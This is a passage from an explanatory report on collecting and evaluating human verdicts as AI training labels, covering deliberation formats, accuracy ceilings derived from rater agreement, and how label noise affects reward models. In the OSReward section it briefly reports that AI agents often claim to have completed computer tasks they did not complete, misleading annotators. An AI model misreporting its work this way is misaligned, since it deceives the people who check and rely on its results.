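Anyone who ran only one group would see only the first row and conclude that discussion had made the labels far more reliable. A bigger group would not solve the problem, because the departure its members share doesn't average out. In this example, reliability can't rise above 40 ÷ 55, or 0.73, at any group size.

Discussion helps when it removes more error than it spreads. If most of the personal departures came from misreading the file, going through it together might cut them to 15 while adding a shared departure of only 3, which would raise the group's reliability to 0.87. At NeurIPS the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out, since the correlation between committees was 0.575 before replies and discussion, and 0.586 afterward.

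The clinicians' ratings show slight evidence of shared departures. Carpenter and colleagues found that the change between rounds varied from group to group, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 points. This estimate covers only shifts that affected all of a group's ratings. If one persuasive member pushed a group up on one scenario and down on another, the two shifts would cancel out.

Four online panels of health care specialists show more directly that members of each group can move closer to agreement without the groups moving closer to each other. For *Conducting Online Expert panels*, 119 specialists agreed to decide which of 11 features belong in the definition of "continuous quality improvement", a term researchers use inconsistently. The organisers randomly assigned them to two panels of about 20 and two of about 40, each with a similar mix of researchers and practitioners. In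 the first week, members rated the features. In the second, they saw their panel's ratings and discussed them on an anonymous message board. In the third, they rated the features again.

After discussion, disagreement within the panels had fallen in 36 of 43 judgments, but agreement between the four panels was only 0.36 (kappa). All four panels reached the same verdict on seven of the 11 features before the discussion and on five after it.

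The fall from seven to five could easily be due to chance. A panel counted a feature as important if more than two thirds of its members rated it above 3 out of 5, so a few changed ratings could reverse its verdict. But there is no sign that convergence within the panels made the panels agree with one another. The two larger panels agreed with each other slightly more than the two smaller ones did (kappa of 0.38 against 0.24), as we would expect if size improves agreement.

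These panels resemble the hybrid that *A comparison of formal consensus methods used for developing clinical guidelines* recommends, which would combine Delphi's reliability with the fuller understanding of disagreements that comes from discussion. Members could exchange reasons without knowing who held which position, and nobody could dominate by speaking first and loudest. This did not guarantee that different panels would agree. The discussions were also fairly light. Only 62% of the people who rated in the first week contributed to them, and on average members neither agreed nor disagreed that discussion had made them revise their answers.

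### Juries that reach a joint verdict

A jury has to turn its members' views into one decision, and discussion can move that decision away from where most members started. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total. They compared each jury's verdict with the median of the judgments its members gave before deliberating.

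When juries set punitive damages in dollars, their awards were systematically higher than the median member had wanted. The researchers think this happened because it is easier to persuade people to raise an award than to lower it. Another set of juries might well make the same upward shift, so high agreement between juries would not show that the shift was harmless. Researchers can detect the shift only by comparing the awards with the jurors' private judgments.

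The juries' dollar awards were also more erratic than individuals' awards, so discussion made the inconsistency worse. We might expect it to help, since the average of six or twelve arbitrary numbers should be steadier than a single one.

By contrast, when juries rated how severely the defendant should be punished, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones. This could make the ratings more or less reliable. If juries agree about which cases are serious, pushing the ratings apart makes serious and minor cases easier to distinguish. But when two juries hear the same middling case, one may by chance start out slightly severe and the other slightly lenient. If discussion pushes each jury further in its initial direction, their final ratings will be further apart than their members' initial ratings were.

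The dollar scale causes part of the trouble because it has no upper limit and no agreed reference points. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* summarises a book on this research, which reports that jurors share moral intuitions about how bad the defendant's conduct was but still propose erratic amounts. A developer who wants considered verdicts about severity would probably get more consistent labels by asking for a rating on a fixed scale with an example at each level, whatever the deliberation format.

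### Adjudicated labels

Discussion has worked better when the answer was visible in the material and one person could point it out to the others. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, on the five-point scale doctors use. They then reviewed every photograph they had disagreed on, partly in live sessions, until they reached a consensus.

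Individually, the specialists had caught between 74% and 82% of the cases with moderate or worse damage according to that consensus. A majority vote of the three would have caught 88%. It took discussion among the three, who had already looked at every image, to catch the remaining 12%.

This comparison favours discussion because it treats the consensus as correct. If the specialists had talked each other into a mistake, a correct majority vote would have been counted as wrong. But other results make it unlikely that such mistakes explain most of the gain. A specialist reviewed 193 images on which a vote of three general ophthalmologists had differed from the consensus. The most common cause was missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels (36%), followed by artefacts, such as dust on the lens that looks like disease (20%). People can usually settle such questions by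 looking at the image again.

Krause and colleagues trained the grading algorithm on more than 1.6 million images with labels that nobody had adjudicated. They measured its performance with AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a healthy one. As they gave the algorithm sharper images, its AUC for mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when scored against the consensus, but only by about 0.01 against the specialists' majority vote. Finer detail should bring the algorithm's grades closer to the truth, so the larger gain against the consensus also suggests that the specialists had picked up real details through discussion. The test wasn't fully independent, because the researchers had chosen the algorithm's settings using other images adjudicated in the same way.

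The specialists reached some of their consensus by adopting conventions that another panel might have set differently. The official scale is ambiguous in places, such as whether an image with many haemorrhages shows moderate or severe disease, and many disagreements disappeared once the specialists agreed on more precise boundaries.

*Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) compared in-person and remote deliberation using five panels of three specialists, who all graded the same 499 images. One panel settled its disagreements in person. The other four worked remotely, passing each disputed image from one member to the next until they agreed. Each remote panel's kappa with the in-person panel was between 0.92 and 0.96, so changing both the people and the procedure made very little difference. Two of the remote panels graded specific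 features of each image as well as its overall severity, and they reached agreement in fewer rounds than the other two.

These figures show that verdicts can be highly reproducible after discussion. They are not directly comparable with the 0.41 for one pair of nominal groups, because this version of kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of one grade barely lowers the score. A change of format sometimes has a larger effect. The postal panel on cataract surgery approved far fewer operations than the one that met in person.

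AI developers now use adjudication for long and complicated material. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts on whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer or phone, such as finding information on a website or editing a file. Three annotators independently read the full record of each of 1,128 runs, including every screenshot, and wrote down their reasons. All three agreed on 75% of the runs. Two senior reviewers examined each of the other 282 together and issued a final verdict. The team discarded 109 runs with quality problems and kept 1,019. The process, including a later recheck of difficult runs, took about 800 hours, or 43 minutes per run.

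This design saves effort because people discuss only where they disagree, and the written reasons give the reviewers something to assess. Any two annotators agreed on 83.3% of runs. For a two-way verdict, that rate implies a Krippendorff's alpha of at most about 0.67, so the "calibrated" alpha of 0.797 that Sun and colleagues report presumably includes some adjustment.

These agreement figures describe the first, independent round of labelling. To find out how reliable the final verdicts are, a second pair of senior reviewers would have to judge the same disputed runs without seeing the first pair's decisions. The recheck gives a rough idea of their reliability, as reviewers re-examined 373 runs, most of them difficult, and corrected 18 labels (about 5%) that were simply wrong. The error rate is probably lower in the full set, where most runs were easier.

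Sending only disagreements to a reviewer also leaves shared mistakes uncorrected. Agents often claim to have completed a task when they have not, and trained annotators briefly believed some of these claims. If all three annotators believe one, their unanimous verdict becomes the label. A project can check for this by mixing a random sample of unanimous cases in with the disputed ones, without telling the reviewers which are which.

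### Choosing a format for training labels

Adjudication suits questions that someone can check, such as whether an agent saved the right file or whether Massachusetts cut its spending. It costs little more than private judgment and has the best supporting evidence. A reviewer who sees that two of three annotators said "success" may simply side with them, so showing the reasons without the count would be better. The project should also record how often the reviewer overrules the majority. If this almost never happens, a majority vote would produce almost the same labels at a lower cost.

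Adjudication makes much less sense for deciding which of two patients should get a kidney. A senior reviewer can correct someone who misread the waiting times, but if the raters disagree about how much a long wait should matter, the ruling replaces their range of views with the reviewer's values. Private reflection preserves that range and keeps people's errors independent.

Given the time each method takes (see the first table), it is hard to improve on private reflection when the aim is to predict what people in general would conclude. A nominal group of five spends 270 person-minutes on each case, which is enough time for nine people to judge it alone. With the variances used above, the average of those nine judgments would have a reliability of 40 ÷ (40 + 45 ÷ 9), or 0.89. This is slightly better than the nominal group's 0.87, even though that figure comes from the favourable example,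 where discussion removed most personal errors and added few shared ones.

But if seven of the nine overlook the same line in a patient's file, the group's average will be reliably wrong, while a discussion gives the other two a chance to point it out. This happened with the retinal images that a majority vote missed. For cases that mix facts and values, a project could have people settle the facts and the meaning of the criteria together, then judge the case without hearing each other's verdicts. This would limit their discussion to arguments that someone can check, although none of these studies tested the procedure.

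Delphi is a reasonable compromise when the raters are experts who can't easily meet. It lets someone with an unusual rating notice that they may have missed something, and the group can be large. The drawback is that raters may move towards the median without being given a reason to. Asking them to explain any changes would help to distinguish corrections from conformity.

A jury's verdict is the right label if the model is meant to predict what juries or committees will decide together. The model should then also learn the shift away from the median member's view. Several juries need to hear each case, because a single verdict can't show how often other juries would decide differently.

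The hospital in the kidney study could compare its own groups before choosing a format. If the two discussion groups agreed with each other no more often than the two private groups did, the hospital would have little reason to pay for discussion in the rest of its dataset, unless the discussions had revealed mistakes that most people were making alone.

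## Calculating the highest accuracy a predictor can reach

Whichever format the hospital chooses, some of its verdicts would come out differently if the same people deliberated again. No model can predict this variation from the patients' files. The accuracy ceiling is the highest accuracy that any predictor can achieve on average against such verdicts. Unless the hospital knows roughly what the ceiling is, it can't tell whether a model that matches 80% of its verdicts could improve a lot or hardly at all.

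### The ceiling for a yes-or-no verdict

Suppose a committee would give the kidney to the younger of two patients in eight out of ten deliberations. A model given only the file does best by always predicting the younger patient, and it will be right 80% of the time. In general, if the most common verdict on a case has probability m, the highest accuracy a model can reach on that case is m.

One deliberation doesn't reveal m. If the hospital repeats the deliberation, it can see whether the two verdicts match, which happens when both are the modal verdict or both are the other one:

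agreement = m² + (1 − m)²

If the committee picks the younger patient in 80% of deliberations (m = 0.8), two deliberations reach the same verdict 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04). The best model always predicts the younger patient, so it matches 80% of verdicts. Its rate is higher because its prediction is fixed and only the committee's verdict varies by chance, whereas both verdicts vary when two deliberations are compared. A model that imitated the committee's inconsistency by picking the younger patient at random 80% of the time would also match only 68% of verdicts.

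A model can agree with people more than people agree with each other, though researchers often say it can't. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) found the mistaken claim in prominent papers and university lectures, and used simulations to disprove it. In the simplest simulation, two imaginary annotators labelled items yes or no with the same probabilities, as if one person had labelled everything twice. A simple statistical model trained on 1,000 labels then predicted the labels of 100 new items. Its kappa with the annotators averaged about 0.35, while their kappa with each other was 0.16.

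The model often scored higher than the agreement between human annotators, even when the annotators had different thresholds for saying yes, though it could score lower when it lacked information that influenced them. Richie and colleagues cite a review by Boguslav and Cohen, who found 20 real systems that had also scored above human agreement.

### From an agreement rate to a range

The value of m differs from case to case, and a study with two verdicts per case measures only the average agreement, a. To see what this implies for the average ceiling, write d for the lead of the modal verdict over the other one, so that d = 2m − 1. A coin toss has a lead of 0 and a certain verdict has a lead of 1. For a single case:

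ceiling = (1 + d) ÷ 2

agreement = (1 + d²) ÷ 2

If we average the agreement over all cases, the average of d² must be 2a − 1. Because d lies between 0 and 1, it is never smaller than its own square. The average of d is therefore at least 2a − 1, which makes the ceiling at least a. The average of d also can't exceed the square root of the average of d², which gives an upper limit:

a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) ÷ 2

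If two verdicts agree on 82% of cases, the square root is √(2 × 0.82 − 1) = √0.64 = 0.8, and a predictor's highest possible accuracy could be from 82% to 90%. Two invented datasets show that both 82% and 90% are possible.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 64% certain, 36% coin tosses | Modal verdict has a probability of 0.9 on every case |
| Two verdicts match | 82% | 82% |
| Ceiling | 82% | 90% |
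| Three verdicts all match | 73% | 73% |
| Four verdicts split two against two | 13.5% | 4.9% |

A model that scores 82% has reached the ceiling on Dataset A but is eight points below the ceiling on Dataset B. In HealthBench, a real dataset, the physicians who graded AI answers agreed about 78% of the time, so a model that predicts one physician's grade from the answer alone has a ceiling between 78% and 87%.

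More repeats per case narrow the range, because they show whether the disagreements come from a few very uncertain cases or from slight uncertainty about many. A third verdict doesn't help if we only count matches, because the chance that all three match depends on d² alone, just as it does for two. A fourth verdict helps because, with four verdicts, nearly three times as many cases split evenly in Dataset A as in Dataset B. A project with a limited budget may therefore learn more about its ceiling by repeating a random subset of cases four or more times than by collecting a second verdict on every case.

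With many repeats, researchers can estimate m directly as the share of verdicts that match the most common one. This estimate is too high when there are few repeats, because chance helps decide which verdict is most common. Someone who answered by tossing a coin six times would match their own most common answer 66% of the time on average, although nobody could expect to predict more than half the tosses. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, each person judged a repeated pair only six to ten times, so the true ceilings are probably a little lower than the 80% to 94% of answers that matched people's usual choices.

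Researchers can check this by leaving out one of a person's answers, finding the most common choice among the rest, and testing whether it matches the answer they left out. This estimate tends to be too low, so the highest accuracy a predictor can reach should lie between this estimate and the original one.

### The ceiling for NeurIPS decisions

In the NeurIPS experiment, two separate committees judged the same papers. Their deliberated verdicts can be used to calculate the highest accuracy a model could reach if it read a submitted paper and predicted whether a committee would accept it.

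A withdrawal is one decision by the authors and not two by the committees, so the calculation leaves withdrawn papers out. On the remaining 764, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the committees split on 203 and agreed on 561, or 73.4%. The upper limit is then:

(1 + √(2 × 0.734 − 1)) ÷ 2 = 0.842

No predictor that sees only the paper can expect to be right about more than roughly 84.2% of decisions.

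One committee accepted 206 of the papers and the other accepted 195, so 1,127 of the 1,528 decisions were rejections. A model that always predicted rejection would therefore be right 73.8% of the time, slightly more often than the committees agreed with each other. The highest accuracy a predictor can reach must be at least that high, so it lies between 73.8% and 84.2%.

The ceiling would be at the top of this range only if every paper had an 84% chance of getting its more likely decision, which would be acceptance for about 15% of papers and rejection for the rest. At the bottom of the range, roughly half of the papers would have no chance of acceptance and the others would have a 50% chance. Even a perfect judge of papers could then do no better than predict rejection every time. The true ceiling is presumably somewhere between, but two committees per paper are too few to determine where.

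A model that predicted 80% of the decisions correctly would be only about six points better than one that always predicted rejection, but that would be at least 60% of the improvement these limits allow. The limits are also estimates, and with 764 papers, sampling error alone means the upper one could be anywhere from about 82% to 86%. A model could also score above its limit by luck on a small test set.

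### Independence assumptions

The calculation assumes that both committees had the same chance of accepting a given paper and that neither committee's decision influenced the other's. To support these assumptions, the organisers randomly split each paper's reviewers and area chairs between two copies of the paper, assigned different senior area chairs to each copy, and barred anyone recruited later to review one copy from reviewing the other.

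If the committees had influenced each other, they would have agreed too often and the calculated limit would be too high. When one person judges the same case twice, remembering the first judgment also makes the limit too high, while learning between sessions can make it too low.

The limit also depends on the model having no information about the particular committee. A model with information about which reviewers are harsh might correctly predict more than 84.2% of decisions.

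When a question has a correct answer, the ceiling limits how well a model can match the recorded verdicts but not how often it can be right. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes the agreement between two annotators, which researchers can observe, from each annotator's accuracy against the true answer, which they can't. Suppose readers correctly judge Romney's claim about Massachusetts in eight sessions out of ten. A model that always gave the correct answer would match only 80% of their verdicts.

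### The ceiling for ratings

For ratings on a scale, developers often report the correlation between a model's predictions and the ratings. Each rating has a stable part, the average the person would give over many sessions, and noise that differs between sessions. Reliability, r, is the stable part's share of the total variance. If the noise is independent across sessions and has the same variance in each, r is also the correlation between ratings from two sessions.

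A predictor that knows nothing about a session's noise can correlate with the observed rating only through the stable part:

correlation with observed rating = correlation with stable part × √r

A predictor's correlation with the stable part of the judgments can't exceed 1, so its correlation with the judgments from one session can't exceed √r, where r is the correlation between two sessions. This ceiling is higher than r because noise in both sessions weakens the correlation between them, whereas a model's predictions can be free of noise.

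For the moral dilemmas, where the correlation between sessions was 0.66, the ceiling is √0.66, or 0.81. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's margin of error for the correlation puts the ceiling between 0.76 and 0.85. Their correlations compare people who rated the same dilemma, so a model could reach the ceiling only if it predicted each person's stable view, not just what people usually think of the dilemma.

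Spearman's correction divides a model's observed correlation by √r to estimate how well the model predicts the stable part of the ratings. If a model's correlation with the dilemma ratings were 0.65, its estimated correlation with people's stable views would be 0.65 ÷ 0.81, or 0.80.

### Dividing a score by people's self-consistency

Some studies divide a model's score by how consistent people are with themselves. A result of 1 means the model matches a person's answers as well as the person does in a later session. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports these ratios beside the raw scores.

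An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants then answered a long set of questions, including much of the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes and circumstances. Two weeks later, they answered the same questions again. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 received each person's interview and some of their survey answers, and predicted answers that the researchers had withheld. The highest accuracy a predictor can reach is calculated the same way for these ordinary survey answers as for deliberated verdicts.

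| Predictor | Matching answers | Divided by self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Model with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | about 0.75 |

The 0.92 overstates how well the model predicts individuals, because giving everyone the sample's most common answer, which requires no knowledge of anyone in particular, already scores about 0.75. The model closed 67% of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency (13.5 of 20.2 points).

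The highest accuracy a predictor can reach may also be above people's self-consistency. When a question has several options, the chance that two answers match is the sum of the options' squared probabilities. That sum is at least m², the square of the most likely option's probability, so the ceiling can be as high as √a, the square root of the agreement rate. With agreement of 79.5%, the ceiling could be up to 89%, and the model may have achieved only 82% of what was possible. It certainly had some room to improve, because a smaller model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%.

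On questions that nearly everyone answers alike, a model can get a perfect adjusted score even if it can't predict who will answer differently. In an earlier analysis, GPT-4o matched 94% of answers to one question about the police, which gave it an adjusted score of 1, but its correlation with people's answers was −0.01.

How researchers calculate the adjustment can matter as much as the model. For five personality traits, the predictions from interviews and surveys had an average correlation of 0.86 with people's scores, and people's own scores correlated at 0.95 between sessions. The study's adjusted figure is 1.00, but dividing 0.86 by 0.95 gives 0.91, and Spearman's correction gives 0.88. The study's figure is probably higher because it averages a ratio calculated for each person, and that ratio can be well above 1 for someone whose own answers were inconsistent.

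Researchers can also correct for inconsistency in the model's answers, but this may hide a real weakness, because someone who asks an inconsistent model a question once still gets a noisy answer. Claude Opus 5.5 matched about four percentage points more of the survey answers than GPT-4o did. After Park and colleagues corrected the correlations for noise in both the people's and the models' answers, the two models were indistinguishable, because GPT-4o's answers varied more between runs and so received a larger correction.

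Park and colleagues note that accuracy has no equivalent of Spearman's correction. A clear report would give the raw accuracy, the score of the best constant answer, how often people give the same answer when asked again, and the range this implies for the highest accuracy a predictor can reach.

Participants also played games in which they could share money or keep it. Within each game, their choices in the two sessions correlated at 0.44 on average, which implies a ceiling of about 0.66 for any predictor's correlation with those choices. The model's predictions reached only 0.11, so most of the shortfall came from the model rather than from inconsistency in the participants' choices.

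### One rater's verdict and a panel's verdict

An accuracy ceiling applies only to the kind of verdict it was measured on. Suppose each member of a large pool has a 70% chance of giving the kidney to the younger patient. A model that predicts one member's verdict can be right at most 70% of the time. If five members vote separately and the majority decides the label, the younger patient wins 84% of the time, so the ceiling rises to 84%. With 15 members, it is 95%.

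A model that always predicts the younger patient would score 70%, 84% or 95% on this case, depending on how the project makes its labels. A developer who calculated the highest possible accuracy from agreement between individuals, but tested the model on majority votes, could wrongly conclude that the model had exceeded it. If the developer instead used majority votes for the calculation and individual judgments for the test, they could reject a model that predicts as well as the labels allow.

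The ceiling for ratings changes similarly. These figures use the variances from the earlier kidney example and describe how well a model can rank cases.

| Rating to predict | What the model knows | Reliability | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score from one person | The case | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| One score from one person | The case and that person's stable reactions | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Average score of four people | The case | 0.78 | 0.88 |

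The last two ceilings are almost equal, but reaching them takes different kinds of knowledge. The model has to learn how a person differs from everyone else to predict her judgments, whereas it can predict the average of four people just from what people generally think, because averaging removes much of the individual variation.

These panel figures rest on the assumption that people judge separately. When a group discusses each case, the only way to find the highest accuracy a predictor can reach is to repeat the whole procedure with another group.

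### Easy cases and hard cases

A ceiling measured on easy cases will be too high for hard ones. Keswani and colleagues measured how often people kept to their usual choice between two patients. Their figures imply a ceiling of about 94% for the pair with the most stable answers and about 80% for the pair with the least stable. A model that scored 79% on the least stable pair would be nearly as accurate as possible, but it would look poor to anyone who expected 94%.

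The same study has such a mismatch. The researchers chose the six repeated pairs to cover a range of difficulty, but generated the other pairs, apart from attention checks, by drawing each patient's details at random. The consistency of people's answers on the six pairs therefore doesn't show how close the researchers' models came to the ceiling on the random pairs.

How often people repeat their answers also depends on the form of the question. Participants in Park and colleagues' study repeated 88% of their yes-or-no answers but only 72% of their answers on ordered scales. The overall figure of 79.5% would be a misleading standard for a test made up entirely of either kind of question.

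Correlations also depend on how much the cases differ. If the hospital in the kidney example tested its model only on borderline patients, the variance between cases might fall from 40 to 10. Reliability would then drop from 0.47 to 0.18 and the ceiling from 0.69 to 0.43, even if people judged just as carefully. Adding a few very clear cases would raise the ceiling again.

The safest approach is to repeat a random sample of cases from the test set. If researchers want separate ceilings for easy and hard cases, they should sort the cases by something other than the verdicts they are comparing, such as the number of facts on each side. If they classified a case as hard whenever the two verdicts differed, agreement on hard cases would always be zero.

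### Fast and slow judgments from the same sitting

A model can legitimately exceed a ceiling measured across sessions if its input includes something the person said on the day of the judgment it is predicting. Evans and colleagues suggested using people's fast judgments to help predict their slow ones, since fast judgments are much cheaper to collect. In their study of political claims, people gave a probability within 30 seconds, then had another 90 seconds to change it, then another six minutes. People made all three judgments in one sitting and could leave their first answer unchanged.

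Suppose a reader would conclude that Romney's claim is false in eight sessions out of ten. In the other two, she is in a trusting mood and leans towards "true" from the start. Her fast judgment will often reveal that mood, so a model that copied that judgment could predict her conclusion almost every time without having learned any more about what she usually concludes. A model that knows only the reader and the claim can be right at most 80% of the time.

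The size of the effect depends on how much of the occasion noise lasts for the whole sitting. In the kidney example, one person's stable reactions to cases have a variance of 65 and the remaining noise has a variance of 20, so the ceiling across sessions is √(65 ÷ 85), or 0.87. If 15 of the 20 comes from a mood that affects both her fast and slow judgments, the ceiling rises to √(80 ÷ 85), or 0.97, for a model that can infer the mood from her fast judgment.

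Developers can test for this by scoring the same predictions against a slow verdict from another day, when the earlier mood should no longer help. If the model's score falls sharply, it was probably relying on occasion noise. Park and colleagues ran a similar test because their model's inputs and the answers it predicted both came from the first round of the study. They also scored the model against answers from two weeks later, and its versions ranked in the same order. This suggests that shared noise doesn't explain why interviews and surveys helped, though it could still have inflated the scores somewhat.

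Copying answers from the interviews can have a similar effect. The interviews explicitly contained the answers to about one in ten of the scored survey questions. If someone misremembers a fact in the interview and again in the survey an hour later, the model is marked correct for repeating the mistake, and the person's measured consistency falls if they correct it two weeks later.

If a model is meant to save someone the last six minutes of thought, it is still reasonable to train it to predict a slow judgment from the same sitting. But the accuracy ceiling across sessions is then the wrong standard. The right one is hard to measure because nobody can think through the same case twice from the same starting point.

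## Training on verdicts that vary

Random errors in a set of verdicts limit how well any model can match those verdicts, but a model with enough examples can still learn the right answers. Errors that consistently go in one direction do more damage, because the model learns them as if they were part of the target.

Suppose every case in the hospital's training data has a right answer and each label is wrong 15% of the time, at random. Among 100 similar cases in which the younger patient should get the kidney, about 85 labels will favour the younger patient and 15 the older. Nothing in the files distinguishes those 15 cases, so a model trained to match as many labels as possible will choose the younger patient in all 100. Every choice will be right, but only about 85 will match the labels. If five people label each test case and the majority decides, the majority is right 97% of the time (0.85⁵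 + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² = 0.973), so the same model will match 97% of the majority labels.

Now suppose all the errors have one cause. Raters overlook a line about an earlier transplant on the last page of the file, and in 15% of cases that line should have changed the verdict. Because these files all contain such a line, the model can learn the mistake and will ignore the line too.

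| | Random errors | Errors from the overlooked line |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 15% | 15% |
| Model's score against single labels | 85% | 100% |
| Model's score against the majority of five | 97% | 100% |
| Model's score against the right answers | 100% | 85% |

The hospital can run only the first two tests, and the worse model looks better on both. More labels from the same raters wouldn't help, because the raters would overlook the same line.

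Many errors fall between these extremes. If raters missed the line only 40% of the time, most labels on the affected cases would be right. The model would still choose the right patient, but with 60% confidence when it should be certain. This matters more in RLHF, where training uses the size of a predicted score as well as the ranking.

Whether an error is random can also depend on how a project assigns its judges. If one strict judge labels every case, the model learns that judge's strictness. If each case goes to one of 20 judges at random, their strictness and leniency roughly cancel out across cases, and a model that sees only the case file learns what the 20 tend to conclude. Random assignment turns level and pattern noise into random error, but it can't remove a bias that all 20 share.

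### How label errors affect reward models

In RLHF, a reward model is the model that imitates people's ratings. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained two reward models on people's choices between AI replies, after randomly swapping some of the labels. It then measured the gap between each model's scores for preferred and rejected replies. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved this gap in the smaller model, while halving it in the larger model took about 33%. The share of pairs ranked correctly did not fall correspondingly. This makes sense because a few swapped labels weaken the evidence for the better reply without reversing it.

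When the researchers swapped half of the labels, the labels no longer contained any information about people's preferences. The reward model still ranked replies, but it relied more on length, and the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39. Heavy random error can therefore produce a systematic bias, because a model with little else to learn from relies on simple features.

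Moderate random error is much less harmful. According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels replaced by random ones scored 0.804 on a standard test, close to its score with no labels replaced. It scored 0.757 with half of them replaced and 0.532, about chance, with all of them replaced.

The systematic shift in the labels that barely changed that model's score appears to have concerned how raters used a scale with several strengths of preference. Someone who chooses "much better" wherever others choose "slightly better" still prefers the same reply, so the result need not contradict the kidney example. The overlooked line in that example is worse because it affects only some cases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a rater's temporary state can do the same kind of damage if it matters more for some prompts than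 others and many raters share it. This is a prediction based on earlier research about label errors, and the paper does not test it on reward models.

A project can't find such errors by studying the flawed labels alone. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that the error rates for individual examples generally can't be worked out from noisy feedback, so it uses a small set of clean labels to estimate them. The hospital could create such a set by going through every fact in 50 files with the raters before they give their verdicts. If the new verdicts differ from the old ones mainly for patients who had an earlier transplant, the hospital has found the line the raters overlooked. This works for mistakes about facts but not for differences in values.

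### One verdict on many training cases

Random errors in the verdicts slow learning. When the two verdicts are about equally common, a 15% error rate reduces the correlation between any fact in the file and the label to 70% of its error-free value (1 − 2 × 0.15). If a fact predicts the verdict only weakly, the model needs about twice as many cases to learn its effect equally well (1 ÷ 0.7²).

Majority labels are cleaner but cost more. The majority of five is wrong 2.7% of the time, so its correlation with each fact is about 95% of the error-free value. The value of one majority label, measured in single labels, is:

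(0.947 ÷ 0.7)² = 1.83

Five verdicts on one case are therefore worth about as much as one verdict each on 1.83 cases. Given a choice, the hospital should collect one verdict on each of five different cases, unless preparing a case is expensive. By the same rough calculation, five verdicts per case are better value than one when preparing a file costs more than about 3.8 times as much as a verdict on it.

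Experiments mostly support this, and *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) summarises the exceptions. In 2021 Chen and colleagues found that single labels on more examples were better for adapting modern language models when the errors were realistic. In 2008 Sheng and colleagues found the opposite for some decision-tree methods when labels were very noisy. Lin and colleagues found that the better choice could depend on the subject and the learning algorithm's settings.

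*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) examined how much each extra verdict on a case improves a prediction of how the whole panel will divide. In three datasets about emotions in conversation, the first extra verdict improved the prediction 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as the second. In all 15 comparisons with a fixed budget, spreading verdicts across cases did better than concentrating them on fewer cases, and it did significantly better in 14.

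Projects can also choose between a few slow verdicts and many fast ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) tested a similar choice on five yes-or-no tasks, pricing good labels at $1 and weak ones at 10 cents. With up to $64 to spend, buying only weak labels was best. Between $256 and about $1,000, a mixture was best, and above that, only good labels were worth buying.

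The price ratio was arbitrary. For the hospital, a 30-second judgment costs a sixtieth as much as a half-hour verdict, so the thresholds would be different. The kind of error also matters, because if people in a hurry never reach the last page of the file, buying more fast judgments will only make the model more confident that the earlier transplant is irrelevant.

### Several verdicts on some test cases

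Dorner and Hardt proved that if the aim is to pick the better of two yes-or-no models, a large enough labelling budget should go on one label per test case. Many benchmarks instead take a majority vote on each case, on the assumption that a test set needs cleaner labels than a training set. Majority voting increases the better model's expected lead, but the same budget then covers fewer cases, which makes the measured lead less precise. If labels are wrong 15% of the time, using the majority of five increases the expected lead by 35%, but cutting the number of cases to a fifth more than doubles the sampling error.

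In a numerical check of nearly five billion combinations of settings, including small test sets, one label per case was also consistently best. The result can fail if label errors favour the worse model or if cases themselves are costly. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in real ratings, where rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

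Other studies found the opposite. In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues simulated comparisons between two models using people's judgments about offensive comments, unsafe chatbot conversations and tweets about jobs. For every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models gave a reproducible comparison with no more than 1,000 verdicts in total, but the smallest sufficient total almost always involved more than ten verdicts per case. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 verdicts per case could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer verdicts on more cases.

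The two groups tested different things. Dorner and Hardt assumed that each case has a correct verdict and that each model gives one answer. Pandita and colleagues simulated one model whose answers vary exactly as people's do and another whose answers vary slightly differently, so their simulation partly tests whether a model reproduces the spread of human verdicts. One verdict per case provides very little information about that spread. As we would expect, extra verdicts helped most with scores that compare the whole spread.

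These budgets may also be too small. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took into account that one person's verdicts on different cases resemble each other. Doing so raised the best number of raters per case from 40 to 100 for one way of scoring models on the chatbot conversations.

For slow verdicts, a compromise makes sense. Suppose the hospital can pay for 1,200 verdicts at half an hour each. It could use 800 for training, with one verdict per case, and another 200 for one verdict on each of 200 test cases. It could use the last 200 to get four more verdicts on each of 50 test cases chosen at random. The hospital could then compare models on all 200 test cases and use the 50 to estimate roughly how high the accuracy ceiling is. If it wanted to compare models by how well they predict the spread of verdicts, it could instead use the last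 200 to get ten more verdicts on each of 20 test cases.

### Majority labels and the full spread

A project with several verdicts on each training case has to decide what to do with them.

| Method | What the model learns to predict | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | The most common verdict | A 3–2 vote counts the same as 5–0 |
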